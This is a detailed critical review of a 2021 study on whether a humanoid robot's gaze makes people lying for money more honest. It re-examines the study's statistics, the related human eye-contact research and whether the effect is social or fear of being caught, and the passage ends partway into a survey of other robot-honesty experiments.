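# Agnieszka Wykowska's Study of Robot Gaze and Human Honesty

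## Wykowska's research and the human evidence on being watched

*Robot Gaze Behavior Affects Honesty in Human-Robot Interaction* (Schellen, Bossi and Wykowska, 2021) tested whether people who can lie to a robot for money become more honest after it looks at them. People who had just lied were more often truthful on the next turn if the robot looked at them than if it looked away. The robot's gaze made no measurable difference after a true answer.

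Agnieszka Wykowska, the senior author, leads a research unit at the Istituto Italiano di Tecnologia in Genoa that studies human-robot interaction, or how people perceive, treat and work with robots. Most of its work uses iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot that the institute built for research. iCub can turn its head and eyes towards or away from a person, but its face, like most robots' faces, has few moving parts, and its expressions are easy to misread. The European Research Council funded the group's InStance project, short for "intentional stance", which studied when people treat such a robot as having a mind.

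### The intentional stance and how the group measures it

The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term "intentional stance". In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, a paper from Wykowska's group, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) explain it as one of three ways of predicting what something will do. A chemist predicts how molecules behave from the laws of physics (the physical stance). A driver who knows nothing about the atoms in the brake still expects pressing it to slow the car, because cars are designed to do that (the design stance). Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

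People can take the intentional stance toward a thing whether or not it has beliefs. Someone who asks a phone's voice assistant why it is so stupid has taken the stance for a moment, and may drop it soon after. The group therefore asks when people explain a robot's behaviour by what it wants or thinks, and when they explain it by how it works.

Marchesi and colleagues wrote a questionnaire with 34 short picture stories. Each has three photographs of iCub doing something, such as grasping an object or looking at a person, and two sentences that explain it. One sentence gives a mechanical explanation, such as a calibration or a malfunction, and the other a mental one, such as curiosity or a desire. Respondents move a slider towards the sentence they find more plausible, which gives a score from 0 (fully mechanical) to 100 (fully mental).

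The average among 106 Italian speakers was 40.73, a modest lean towards the mechanical. Marchesi and colleagues show that this is significantly above 0, but almost any mixture of answers would be on a scale with no negative values. The spread is more informative. The most mechanical story averaged about 10 and the most mental one about 78, and people tended to push the slider well to one side. Of the 89 respondents who had no experience with robots, 62 leaned mechanical overall and 27 leaned mental.

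Company in the picture may matter too, although Marchesi and colleagues conclude otherwise. They ran a principal-components analysis, which looks for items that people answer alike, and found no grouping by the number of humans in the scene. But that is a test of which scores move together, not of how high they are. Their own item averages come to about 54 for the eleven stories with one human in them and about 35 for the twenty-one with iCub alone. The six most "mental" stories all have exactly one human in them. (The two stories with two humans scored low, at 33 and 24, and the stories differ in plenty of other ways, so this is a hint and not a clean comparison.)

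The questionnaire also has no human baseline. The group tried a version with a person in iCub's place, but respondents found it very strange to explain a person's movements by motor calibration. So a score of 40.73 cannot be compared with how people would score a human.

A larger limitation here is that the questionnaire measures what people say about a robot when asked. Marchesi and colleagues say they did not address more implicit forms of the stance. One respondent may pick "iCub was curious" as a convenient way of talking, while another may reject it on reflection and still behave towards the robot as if it were somebody.

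Most research on trust between people and robots asks whether the user trusts the machine, which usually means expecting it to make few errors. Schellen and colleagues instead studied whether the user would be honest with the robot. Their practical reason was that a robot shopkeeper will meet customers whose interests differ from its own. Their theoretical reason was that discomfort at deceiving a robot could serve as an "implicit marker" of treating it as a social agent. Few people feel bad about typing a false date of birth into a web form, so if they feel bad about misleading iCub, they are presumably treating it as more than a form.

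The idea is neat, but it relies on two inferences. A count of lies does not measure discomfort, and a person may stop lying for reasons unrelated to the other party's feelings or opinions, most obviously the risk of a penalty.

### Pictures of eyes

The expectation that a robot's gaze might make people more honest came from research on humans, much of which used only pictures. The best-known study took place in a workplace coffee room where people paid for their drinks on trust. Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts (2006) put a new photograph by the money box each week, alternating between staring eyes and plants. People paid up to three times as much in the weeks with eyes, according to *Katseen vaikutus valehteluun* ("The effect of gaze on lying"), a Finnish master's thesis by Zilliacus (2019) that reviews this literature.

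It is hard to say whether that was an effect on honesty, because Bateson's team did not track how much each person paid. The eyes may have shamed non-payers into paying or made people who already paid more generous. Cai, Huang, Wu and Kou (2015) tested dishonesty more directly by letting people overstate their performance on a set of tasks. Zilliacus reports that participants exaggerated just as much in front of a drawing of eyes as in front of a control picture, even though the same drawing made them share more money with others. Zilliacus suggests that a drawing may be too weak a reminder of being watched, and that a photograph might have worked.

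Later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, find some effect but differ in how much importance they give it. Dear, Dutton and Fox (2019), in *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?*, combined 15 experiments with 2,035 people and found that images of eyes cut the risk of antisocial behaviour by 35%. They had argued in advance that eyes should deter bad behaviour more reliably than they encourage generosity, because bad behaviour damages a reputation more consistently than generosity improves it. They left out the coffee-room study because it could not separate honesty from generosity.

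*How do eye cues affect behaviors?*, a broader analysis by Ruibing Wang, Yunping Wang and colleagues (2023), was less favourable. It pooled 216 effects from 91 articles on all kinds of behaviour. Eye cues shifted how much of something people did by an average of 0.117 standard deviations, which is small, and changed the odds of their doing it at all by about a quarter. The type of behaviour made no significant difference, which gives no support to the argument that eyes work better against misconduct. The type of image made no significant difference either, so there is little support for Zilliacus's explanation of the null result with the drawing.

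Nettle (2022) still defends the coffee-room result in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*. Nettle counts several later field studies as successful conceptual replications, including one on charitable donations in a Japanese tavern, and knew of no comparable study that had failed. Nettle also grants that the later effects may have been smaller than the original, so the threefold rise in payments is probably a poor guide to the effect's usual size.

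### The Tampere experiment

The closest human precedent for the robot study is *Eye contact reduces lying*, published in 2018 by Jonne Hietanen and colleagues at the University of Tampere in Finland. It used a live person rather than a picture. In Tampere University's *New results on eye contact and lying*, Hietanen describes it as the first study to show the effect with actual eye contact and with lying, rather than dishonesty in general, as the outcome.

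Zilliacus co-authored the article, and the thesis appears to describe the same experiment. The thesis reports recruiting 51 people, the same number given for the published study in The Swaddle's news item *Researchers confirm a link between eye contact and lying*. The figures below come from the thesis, and the article's may differ in detail, for instance if it excluded different participants.

The participant sat facing a research assistant of the same sex, who posed as a second participant. Each had a computer, and a panel stood between them. The panel had a liquid-crystal window, 38 centimetres high and 22 wide, that could switch between clear and opaque. The participant believed that the study was about bodily reactions during a game, and wore electrodes for skin conductance (how well the skin conducts electricity, which increases with sweating) that made the story plausible.

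In each round, the window cleared for 4.4 seconds while the computer appeared to draw a colour at random. During that time the assistant, with a neutral expression, looked either straight at the participant's face or down at the computer screen. The window then went opaque and the participant saw a red or a blue circle. The participant then reported a colour to the opponent, and could report either one whatever the screen had shown.

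Only a report of "red" could score, so a blue circle was a temptation. The opponent could accept the report or check it:

| What the participant reported | Opponent did not check | Opponent checked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Red", truthfully | Participant gains 1 point | Opponent loses 3 points |
| "Red", as a lie | Participant gains 1 point | Participant loses 5 points |

The winner was supposed to get a cinema ticket, but everyone got one. The computer scripted the checks so that they never caught a lie. Zilliacus explains that being caught might itself change how much people lied, and that some participants would have been caught more often than others.

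The circle was blue in 60 of the 120 rounds. The assistant looked at the participant's face (direct gaze) in 30 of those and down (averted gaze) in the other 30. Zilliacus analysed data from 44 people, after excluding two because of problems with the set-up and five who had guessed both the research question and that the opponent was not an ordinary participant. These 44 told an average of 10.75 lies under direct gaze and 11.84 under averted gaze, a statistically significant difference (t(43) = 2.228, p = 0.031).

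The effect is also small, about one lie fewer in 30 chances, which means people lied 36% of the time rather than 39%. The thesis's figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 2.1 lies, so the true effect could be close to nothing or about twice the estimate. Differences between people were far larger. Some never lied, others lied up to 25 times in 30, and the standard deviation was about 7 lies in both conditions. The comparison works only because each person served as their own control. The p-value was 0.031, so a different rule about whom to exclude might have pushed it above the usual 0.05 threshold.

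Both conditions showed the same live face and only the direction of the gaze changed, so the presence of a person or a pair of eyes cannot explain the difference. The coffee room study could not rule that out. The window was opaque by the time the colour appeared, so nobody was watching the participant's face at the moment of the lie. Any effect of the look must therefore have lasted at least a few seconds after the look ended.

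The reason for the effect is less clear. The theory behind the experiment was that a direct look makes people more aware of themselves as the object of someone else's attention, and so more worried about their reputation. After the game, Zilliacus had participants rate this self-awareness once after the opponent had looked at them through the window and once after the opponent had looked down. The averages on a seven-point scale were 3.14 and 2.86, not a significant difference (p = 0.169). People who reported more self-awareness under direct gaze also did not lie significantly less under it (r = −0.110, p = 0.479).

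This is weak evidence against the theory, because the ratings came after the game and may have missed whatever people felt while playing. A quarter of the participants had also suspected that the opponent was an assistant or was following different instructions. Still, the experiment doesn't support the theory. Zilliacus mentions other possible explanations, such as eye contact building trust or reminding people of their values. A less social explanation is that a player may have taken a direct look as a sign that the opponent was about to check.

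Hietanen's doctoral research also bears on whether these effects should carry over to a face on a screen. Tampere University's *All Eyes on Eye Contact* (2020) summarises an experiment that compared direct and averted gaze in person, in a video call and in a recording. The body's arousal response to eye contact depended on being seen by the other person, but not on being in the same room. So a video link can be enough, at least for arousal, if the other party can see the viewer. Schellen and colleagues relied on a similar argument when they showed iCub on a laptop and told participants that they were connected to it by videoconference.

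In Tampere, the look came before the participant knew whether there would be anything to lie about, so it could not be a response to a lie. Schellen and colleagues instead had iCub look up or look away after each answer, so they could test whether the same look affects someone who has just lied differently from someone who has just told the truth.

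## The 2021 experiment and its results

Schellen and colleagues had participants mark iCub's work in what looked like a memory game. Each participant sat 80 centimetres from a laptop, wearing sensors on one hand for heart rate and skin conductance. The laptop played pre-recorded clips, which the researchers had presented as a videoconference.

### One turn of the game

Coloured circles lit up one at a time, in random order, for a second each. iCub then tried to repeat the sequence, pointing at one circle per turn. It pointed at the right circle half the time and at a random wrong one otherwise. Participants could see the correct answer on their screen, so they did not have to remember anything, and a false answer was unlikely to be accidental.

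The participant had 28 seconds to tell iCub whether it had chosen correctly, by pressing T for correct or F for wrong. A turn was a truthful trial if the answer matched what iCub had done and a deceitful trial if it didn't. iCub then looked either up at the participant or off to the left or right, and pointed at the next colour.

After five practice turns, participants played 100 turns in 10 blocks. A screen at the end of each block showed how many times they had lied, how many of those lies iCub had "caught" and how much money they had. Participants who had just lied therefore did not yet know whether the lie had cost them money, and iCub's gaze was the only immediate response. Schellen and colleagues delayed these results to keep the meaning of the gaze ambiguous.

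They recruited 33 people from a mailing list of volunteers and analysed 30, aged 19 to 58. They excluded one person who gave no response on 80% of turns and two who told almost no lies. (One of those two never lied. The article has the other lying on 0.02% of turns, which is impossible in 100 turns and presumably means 2%.)

### What a lie was worth

A truthful answer earned 5 cents. A lie earned 15 cents if iCub did not catch it and lost 15 cents if it did. In fact, the computer penalised one lie in three at random, and iCub had no way of catching anyone. The expected value of a lie was therefore 2/3 × 15 − 1/3 × 15 = 5 cents, the same as for the truth.

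Lying was riskier than telling the truth. A person who always told the truth would finish with exactly €5, while one who always lied would average €5 but could easily end up with anywhere from about €2 to €8.

Schellen and colleagues chose these payoffs so that nobody would favour lying or honesty "for purely monetary gain". That works for the real odds of being caught, but participants didn't know them. The instructions warned of the risk without giving a probability, so participants could only guess from the block results, and the average person told fewer than three lies per block. If the chance of being caught is q, a lie is worth 15 − 30q cents, which beats the truth only when q is below one third. Because the payoffs were set at the break-even point, a small change in how risky a lie seemed could change which answer looked better.

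None of this money was real. After the experiment, participants learned that everybody received the same payment, €7, whatever they had answered.

### When iCub looked up

iCub looked up after one third of truthful answers and two thirds of lies. The table shows roughly how many turns of each kind this gives over 100 turns for the average participant and for the two extremes.

| Participant | Lies, then a look | Lies, then no look | Truths, then a look | Truths, then no look |
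| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most honest (96% truthful) | 3 | 1 | 32 | 64 |
| Average (73% truthful) | 18 | 9 | 24 | 49 |
| Least honest (47% truthful) | 35 | 18 | 16 | 31 |

Schellen and colleagues call the gaze a "non-informative cue" because it was unrelated to which lies the computer penalised. But iCub looked up twice as often after lies, and an attentive participant could have noticed this and concluded that the robot had some ability to spot them.

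Because the schedule was uneven, we also can't simply compare all turns after a look with all turns after no look. For the average participant, 18 of the 42 looks followed a lie, compared with 9 of the 58 turns without a look. People who lied a lot also got more looks. A fair comparison has to hold the person and the previous answer constant, and Schellen and colleagues did this in two ways.

### The effect of gaze on the next answer

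Participants told the truth on 73% of turns on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between people. They did not lie significantly more or less as the experiment went on (p = 0.27).

The first analysis pooled everyone's answers and sorted them into a table by participant, previous answer, whether iCub had looked, and current answer. A loglinear model predicts how many answers should fall in each cell, first without a particular relationship between these variables and then with it. Δχ² measures the improvement in fit, and for one added relationship it must exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 0.05 level.

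Adding a relationship between iCub's gaze and the next answer improved the model's fit (Δχ² = 5.1, p = 0.024). The previous answer also helped predict the next one (Δχ² = 3.9, p = 0.048). The effect of gaze depended on whether the person had just lied or told the truth (Δχ² = 4.65, p = 0.031), which was the most important result for the study's main claim.

The other analysis, a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, used one comparison per person. For the turns on which a participant had just lied, it compared how often the next answer was truthful after a look and after no look. The test ranks participants by the size of this difference, and V is the sum of the ranks of those who differ in one direction. If gaze makes no difference, the ranks should divide about evenly between the two directions.

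After a lie, participants were more truthful if iCub had looked at them (V = 97.5, p = 0.025). After a truthful answer, the robot's gaze made no significant difference (V = 221, p = 0.41). These two tests alone do not show that gaze matters more after a lie, since one result can be significant and another not without the two differing significantly from each other. The evidence for a difference is the interaction in the pooled analysis.

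Schellen and colleagues plot the size of the effect in a bar chart but don't give the percentages. A rough estimate from the test statistics, the number of answers and the gaze schedule is about 7 to 10 percentage points more truthful answers when a look followed a lie, and close to zero when a look followed the truth. For the average participant, that is one or two extra truthful answers in the 18 turns that came after a lie and a look. The estimate is larger than the difference of under 4 points in the Tampere lying experiment, but much less certain.

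### How strong the statistics are

Schellen and colleagues ran the Wilcoxon test twice, so they applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. The corrected threshold is 0.025. The key p-value is also 0.025, a borderline result that they count as significant.

It may be on the wrong side. A one-sided test checks only for a difference in the predicted direction, and when the result goes that way, its p-value is half that of a two-sided test, which checks both directions. The article doesn't state which kind this was, but readers can check, because the p-value of a Wilcoxon test depends almost entirely on V and the number of people with a usable difference.

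For the turns after a truthful answer, V = 221 with 30 people gives p = 0.82 in a two-sided test and 0.41 in a one-sided test. The article reports 0.41. For the turns after a lie, V = 97.5 does not give a two-sided p of 0.025 with any number of people (27 would give 0.029 and 28 would give 0.017), but it does give 0.025 in a one-sided test with 26 people. Twenty-six is plausible because the test drops anyone whose two percentages are identical, and someone who hardly ever lied can easily have identical percentages.

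This reconstruction uses published figures, and unusual patterns of tied values could change it. If it is right, the two-sided p-value for the main result is about 0.049, which is below the usual 0.05 threshold but above the corrected one. A one-sided test is defensible when researchers commit to a direction in advance. The human research did suggest a direction, but the article's hypothesis is only that people would respond to the look differently after lying than after telling the truth.

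Each person's comparison also rests on very little data. The average participant had about nine turns that followed a lie with no look from the robot. With so few, chance alone would often put a person's two percentages nearly 20 points apart, which is at least twice the estimated effect. The most honest participant had only one or two such turns, so that person's figure could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The Wilcoxon test treats this person the same as someone with 18 turns, and it gives a large difference a high rank even if a single answer produced it.

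The pooled analysis avoids this by giving more weight to people who supplied more data. Its weakness is that it fits a single gaze effect for everyone, although it allows for some people being more honest than others. Suppose that a look makes some people more honest and others less, and that the average effect in the population is zero. A sample of 30 will usually contain somewhat more of one kind than the other. Because the pooled analysis treats each answer as separate evidence about a shared effect, this chance imbalance can look like a general effect.

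*Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models* reports simulations of how much this can matter. They tested for a three-way interaction that did not exist, at a nominal false-positive rate of 5%. When the model let people differ only in their overall level, the actual rate was 6.9% with 4 repetitions and 19.7% with 16. When the model also let people differ in the relevant response, the rate stayed close to 5%. These percentages don't carry over directly, since the simulations used a different kind of model, but p-values of 0.024 and 0.031 are close enough to 0.05 that inflation of this sort could change whether the results are significant.

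The Wilcoxon test properly accounts for differences between people and gives a borderline result, while the pooled tests give slightly lower p-values because they ignore some of those differences. A model that let both honesty and the response to gaze vary from person to person would be better than either. It could also account for whether iCub had just pointed at the right colour, which had a large effect on lying and adds noise to the gaze comparison. Schellen and colleagues offer their raw data to other researchers, so someone could fit such a model.

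Even if the effect is real, the estimate is probably too high. In an experiment this noisy, the average difference has to reach about 7 points to be significant, so a true effect of 3 points would be significant only if the experiment overestimated it. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* gives an example of this general pattern. Across 26 replications, the average effect was 45% of the original size, and 12 failed to reach significance. Those were online experiments, not robot studies, but Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara (2022) argue in *Crisis Ahead?* that human-robot interaction research may have replicability problems too.

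### Lies about iCub's mistakes

Participants lied more often when iCub had pointed at the wrong colour than when it had pointed at the right one (t(29) = 5.5, p < 0.005), a much clearer result than those for gaze. They were more willing to tell iCub that a wrong answer was right than that a right answer was wrong. A Wilcoxon test gave the same result (V = 434, out of a possible 465), so the pattern held for nearly everyone.

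Schellen and colleagues interpret this as something like a white lie. People find it more acceptable to tell someone they did well when they didn't than the reverse. If participants applied that norm to iCub, they were behaving as if its performance mattered to the robot. Schellen and colleagues say this interpretation needs further confirmation.

The T key meant "correct" for every participant, so a habit of pressing it would also produce lies about iCub's mistakes. Suppose a participant answers honestly on 80 turns and presses T without much thought on the other 20. iCub will be wrong on about 10 of those 20 turns, and each T will count as a lie. On the other 10, each T will count as the truth. All of this person's lies will be about mistakes, even though kindness played no part. The experiment therefore cannot separate a preference for praising iCub from a preference for the T key or for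 saying yes.

Caution about money could also matter, because a participant might reasonably think iCub was surer of its right answers than its wrong ones, and so more likely to notice a false "wrong" than a false "correct". Unlike an ordinary white lie, a false "correct" gave the liar a chance at 15 cents.

### Heart rate and skin conductance

Schellen and colleagues expected lying to raise heart rate and skin conductance, as it often does between people. They analysed recordings from 27 participants, after discarding three that were too noisy, and found no significant difference between lies and truthful answers in either measure. The p-value was 0.61 for heart rate in the two seconds after the answer, 0.32 for skin conductance around the moment of answering, and 0.33 for skin conductance from one to five seconds afterwards.

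Schellen and colleagues chose the two-second window for the heart-rate test after seeing in the averaged data that heart rate seemed to rise more for lies there. Choosing a window that way favours finding a difference, so the fact that they still found none is a little more informative than it looks.

They suggest several reasons. A robot on a screen may have less impact than a physically present one. Participants answered whenever they were ready, so two seconds before an answer one person might be weighing up a lie while another was still watching iCub point. The turns also followed each other without a pause, so the signals had no time to settle. This is a serious problem for skin conductance, which starts to respond one to three seconds after an event and takes another one to three seconds to peak. Hietanen, Peltola and Hietanen (2020), in *Psychophysiological responses to eye contact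 in a live interaction*, waited at least 14.5 seconds between trials and started the next one only once skin conductance had returned to its earlier level.

These tests compared lies with truthful answers rather than looks with no looks, so they provide little direct evidence about whether iCub's gaze was arousing. They do provide some indirect evidence, because the later skin-conductance window probably included iCub's reaction, and iCub looked up twice as often after lies. A strong response to its gaze should therefore have raised the average for lies somewhat. But the schedule would have reduced any such response to a third of its size, and noise could easily have hidden what was left.

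The Tampere group's finding that arousal depends on being seen is another reason to expect a weak response. Hietanen and colleagues found that direct gaze raised skin conductance over a two-way video link (p = 0.040) but not when participants knew the camera was disconnected (p = 0.494). In *Mentalizing eye contact with a face on a video* (2018), Lyyra, Myllyneva and Hietanen used pre-recorded faces, as the iCub experiment did, and asked participants to imagine that the person could see them. Direct gaze drew more of their attention to the face but did not increase arousal.

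By that standard, iCub's clips should have raised arousal only in participants who believed the robot could see them. About half of the participants did not believe the video link was live.

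## Social influence or fear of being caught

Schellen and colleagues take the gaze effect as a sign that people treated iCub as a social agent. They point out that the computer chose which lies to penalise regardless of where iCub looked, so a look gave participants no real reason to expect a loss. Yet people behaved differently after a look, and only if they had just lied, so the same movement must have meant something different to them after a lie than after a truthful answer. When asked afterwards why iCub sometimes looked up, 23 of 33 participants said it was conveying doubt or suspicion. On this view, people saw the look as a reaction from somebody who had noticed something, and became more honest in response.

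The strategic explanation is that participants became more honest because lying again now seemed less likely to benefit them. Schellen and colleagues reject this in one sentence, where they "assume" that the effect is social because neither the robot's gaze nor the participant's earlier honesty affected the reward. But participants never saw the computer program that determined the reward, so they could only act on what they believed about the reward.

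### What people meant by suspicion

The questionnaire gives only limited evidence about those beliefs. Of the ten people who did not mention doubt or suspicion, five did not know why iCub looked up and five gave various other explanations. Only one person suspected that the looks might be random. The question, "Why did iCub sometimes look at you?", presupposes a reason. People also answered it after 100 turns, when they may have been interpreting the game in retrospect.

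Schellen and colleagues, citing Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke, caution that answers about a robot's mental state may be shorthand for a less human-like explanation. A driver who says the satnav "thinks" the car is on the motorway usually means only that the satnav has the wrong position. Similarly, "iCub was suspicious" could mean "the system flags some answers". A related limitation appears in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, a study of a questionnaire that puts mechanical and mental explanations at opposite ends of one scale. The two may not exclude each other, so a participant could hold both views of iCub at once.

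Even sincere answers are not evidence against the strategic explanation. As far as participants knew, the robot also caught liars, so a player worried about money would look for signs that it was suspicious. Someone who felt ashamed and someone who was working out the odds of being caught could both naturally answer that "it looked suspicious."

Evidence that participants took the intentional stance towards iCub also does little to establish social influence. A poker player takes that stance towards an opponent without feeling any duty to be honest. Participants could have credited iCub with a mind and still have cared only about the 15 cents.

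"Doubt" could also mean self-doubt. iCub was supposedly struggling with a memory task, and in most lies, participants told it that a wrong choice was right. If it looked up after hearing this, it might have seemed unsure of itself, and some participants may have answered truthfully next time to help it. That would be a social response, but it wouldn't depend on shame or reputation.

### How a look could make lying a worse bet

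In the instructions, Schellen and colleagues told participants that they would lose 15 cents "if iCub catches you deceiving". A robot could conceivably do this. In *Detecting Lies is a Child (Robot)'s Play*, Pasquali, Aroyo and colleagues (2021) describe a gaze-based system that lets iCub detect when its human partner is lying.

With these payoffs, participants expect to earn less by lying than by telling the truth if they think the chance of being caught is above one third. Someone who believes that iCub catches 30% of lies expects 6 cents from a lie, slightly more than from the truth. If a look from the robot raises that belief to 40%, the expected payoff from lying falls to 3 cents, which is less than the truth pays.

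The look came too late to affect the lie it followed, so it could only have influenced participants by changing what they expected from the next lie. They might have thought that iCub was now watching more closely, or that it had caught the last lie and was better at detecting lies than they had assumed. They couldn't check either belief at the time, and the screen at the end of the block showed only how many lies had been caught, not which ones. A participant who had lied three times, received two looks and lost money once could not tell whether the penalized lie was one that had been followed by a look.

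Fear of being caught also predicts the pattern that Schellen and colleagues treat as social. A look after a true answer can't mean that iCub has spotted a lie, so it gives the player no new reason to be careful. But a player who took any look as a sign of close monitoring should have become more honest after true answers too. The strategic explanation therefore depends on players having read the look as a response to their last answer, as does the social explanation.

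Nobody asked participants, before or after a look, how likely they thought they were to be caught, so the strategic explanation is plausible but not established.

### What the gaze schedule gave away

Schellen and colleagues describe the direction of iCub's gaze as randomly determined and "devoid of any inherent meaning". This is only half right. Each look was random, but its probability depended on the participant's answer, with looks following one third of truthful answers and two thirds of lies.

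If someone lies on a share L of turns, the share of looks that follow a lie is

(2/3)L ÷ [(2/3)L + (1/3)(1 − L)] = 2L ÷ (1 + L).

The share of glances aside that followed a lie is L ÷ (2 − L), where L is the lying rate. At the average lying rate of 27%, about 43% of looks followed a lie, compared with about 16% of glances aside. In effect, iCub behaved like a weak lie detector that gave a false alarm on one true answer in three.

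Over the 100 turns, the difference between how often iCub looked up after lies and after true answers was about three standard errors for the average participant. Anyone who kept count therefore had good evidence by the end that the robot could tell lies from truths. Probably few people counted, but a vague sense that iCub could detect lies would have been accurate.

The claim that gaze had no bearing on penalties is similarly true only for any given lie. Across the whole game, about 14% of iCub's looks accompanied a penalised lie, compared with about 5% of its glances aside, because the computer penalised only lies and iCub looked up more often after them.

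Participants saw their losses only in block totals, where the same relationship would show up. A block of ten turns with no lies would have 3.3 looks on average and no penalties, while a block with five lies would have 5 looks and 1.7 penalties. Someone trying to learn from the results screens would therefore tend to find that looks and losses rose together. A look after a particular lie did not predict a penalty, but the delay in the results hid this fact, which would have ruled out the strategic reading.

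The uneven schedule affects how the result can be explained, but it doesn't undermine the comparison between looks and glances aside after a lie. Every lie had the same two-in-three chance of being followed by a look, so the two sets of turns differ only by chance and by what iCub did. If people really were more truthful after the looks, the robot's behaviour caused it.

The existing data could help distinguish these explanations. If people gradually learned that iCub's looks tracked their lies, the gaze effect should have grown over the ten blocks. An immediate social reaction should have been present from the start and might have faded as the robot became familiar. This test would be weak because there were so few lies per block, but it would be easy to run.

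### Who believed the story

Of the 33 participants, 17 believed they were interacting with iCub over a live video link, and 18 believed that their pay depended on their performance. The Italian debriefing sheet prefaced its disclosure that the video call was fake with "come avrai intuito" ("as you will have guessed"), a phrase missing from the English translation.

In principle, these beliefs could help separate the explanations. People who thought their pay was fixed had no money to lose, so an effect among them would point to social influence. People who thought the robot was a recording had nobody to be embarrassed in front of, but might still have feared that a program would catch them lying.

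Schellen and colleagues found no significant difference in overall honesty between people who believed in the live link and people who did not (p = 0.34), or between those who believed their pay depended on performance and those who did not (p = 0.70). They also found no significant gaze effects within these groups, but they acknowledge that the samples were too small for much statistical power.

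With about 15 people in a group, the gaze effect would have to be about 10 percentage points to reach significance. For the difference between two such groups to be significant, their gaze effects would have to differ by about 14 points, which is more than the estimated effect in the whole sample. The null results are therefore almost uninformative. Even a larger sample would leave some ambiguity, since a player can want a high score without believing that anybody will pay for it.

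Belief in being seen strongly affects other responses to gaze. In *There is more to eye contact than meets the eye*, Myllyneva and Hietanen (2015) had participants face a live person through a window like the one in the Tampere lying experiment. In one condition, they convinced participants that a half-silvered mirror prevented the other person from seeing them. The supposed mirror was a transparent sheet, so the view was much the same. Myllyneva's (2016) dissertation, *Psychophysiological Responses to Eye Contact*, reprints the study and gives the results for 21 people. Direct gaze raised skin conductance more than averted gaze when participants thought the other person could see them (p < 0.01), but not when they thought the mirror blocked the other person's view (p = 0.70).

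A second experiment hid the eyes. The other person wore either ordinary dark glasses or an identical-looking pair with the lenses blocked from the inside. Participants had examined both pairs beforehand and knew which the person was wearing. Their skin conductance rose more when the face was turned towards them than when it was turned away, but only with the ordinary glasses. Chen, Helminen and colleagues (2024) again found, in *Autonomic and facial electromyographic responses to watching eyes*, that the response depended on feeling watched. Eye tracking showed that people looked at the face in the same way in every condition.

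These experiments measured arousal, not honesty. Myllyneva and Hietanen also excluded five people who had disbelieved or forgotten the mirror story, whereas Schellen and colleagues kept participants who doubted the video link. If only the believers responded to iCub's gaze, the effect among them would have to be about twice the average, or roughly 14 to 20 points. That is several times the difference in the Tampere lying experiment, which used a real person behind the window. Either the estimate is too high, which is likely anyway, or some people responded without thinking that a robot could see them.

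The second possibility is plausible. According to Tampere University's summary of Jonne Hietanen's dissertation, people showed friendly facial reactions to direct gaze even when they were just watching a video. Some responses to a face may therefore not depend on any belief about who is behind it.

### Does the effect mirror a human one?

Schellen and colleagues say that their findings "mirror and expand on" the Tampere result. In both experiments, people lied less after direct gaze than after averted gaze, but the gaze had a different role in each.

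The Tampere look came before the player had anything to lie about. Its closest match is iCub's look after a true answer, because neither look could be a reaction to a lie. iCub's look after a true answer made no measurable difference, though it could still have had a small effect. By a rough calculation, the margin of error is at least 4 points either way, which is too wide to rule out an effect the size of the Tampere one. Schellen and colleagues did find an effect when iCub looked at the player after a lie, but the Tampere experiment did not test reactions to a lie.

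A closer match would not distinguish social influence from fear of being caught either, because a direct look may also have made Tampere players expect a check. Under that game's scoring, lying made sense only if the player thought the chance of a check was below one in six. If players thought their faces gave them away, a look could easily have raised their estimate above that. Zilliacus asked them afterwards whether their faces could have shown an intention to lie, but did not report their answers in the thesis.

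Schellen and colleagues did not test a human partner in the same game, with the same schedule and penalties, so their study cannot show that a robot's gaze works like a person's. They also did not test a non-social signal, such as a light that came on after two thirds of lies and one third of true answers. If the light made people just as honest, there would be little need to explain iCub's effect by its social qualities. If only the robot's gaze worked, the strategic explanation would be less plausible, though a defender could still argue that people found the light harder to interpret.

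Another useful change would be to have a visible lottery, rather than iCub, decide the penalties. A suspicious robot would then have no power over anyone's money.

The experiment also lacked a condition in which iCub kept still. The robot always either looked up or looked away, so the results can't show whether looking up discouraged lying or looking away encouraged it. A player who had just lied might have taken the robot's looking away as a sign that it had noticed nothing.

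### Shops, hospitality and the next experiments

Schellen and colleagues think their results have direct implications for robots in shops and hospitality, where some users will try to cheat. The concern is reasonable, but their experiment offers designers little guidance. iCub could respond selectively to lies because the computer already had the right answer. A robot at a hotel desk would often have no way to detect whether a guest had lied about the minibar, and if it did, it could correct the bill.

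The robot could instead look at everyone after every answer. But then its gaze would no longer depend on whether the customer had lied, and if the effect came from fear of being caught, it might disappear as customers learned this. Even at face value, the gain is modest. For someone who lies on 27% of turns, an effect of 7 to 10 percentage points after each lie means two or three more true answers in 100.

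Schellen and colleagues suggest having the robot look at participants before they decide, which would make the design similar to the Tampere study's. Wykowska's group has used gaze during decisions in a different game. Robohub reports that 40 people played Chicken, in which two simulated cars head for a collision unless someone yields, and responded more slowly when iCub met their gaze. A version in which participants could lie would show whether iCub's gaze affects honesty when it cannot be a reaction to their last answer.

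They also propose a design better suited to the bodily measures and a more realistic setting, either virtual reality or, preferably, a physically present robot. They expect the gaze effect to be larger there. A robot in the room could seem both better at catching liars and more like a social partner, so a larger effect would not by itself favour either explanation.

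## Other experiments on robots, gaze and honesty

Schellen and colleagues meant their experiment partly to try out a new task that later studies could use in more lifelike settings. None of the experiments below repeats that task, either with a robot in the room or on a screen. Most test whether people cheat less when a robot is present, or whether they cheat machines more readily than they cheat other people. They are still relevant to why iCub's gaze might have made liars more honest.

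### A robot in the room

In *Robot Presence and Human Honesty*, Hoffman, Forlizzi and colleagues (2015) paid 60 people to judge which half of a square contained more dots. In 84 of the rounds, people earned 10 cents for choosing one side and 1 cent for choosing the other, whether or not they were right, but the instructions still asked for accuracy. The cheating index is the share of rounds on which people wrongly chose the better-paid side minus the share on which they wrongly chose the worse-paid side, so honest mistakes should roughly cancel out.

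Some participants worked alone, some with an experimenter across the table, and some with a robot head made from a tablet with two eyes on a moving neck. The experimenter and the robot glanced at the participant on the same schedule, and neither could see the participant's screen.

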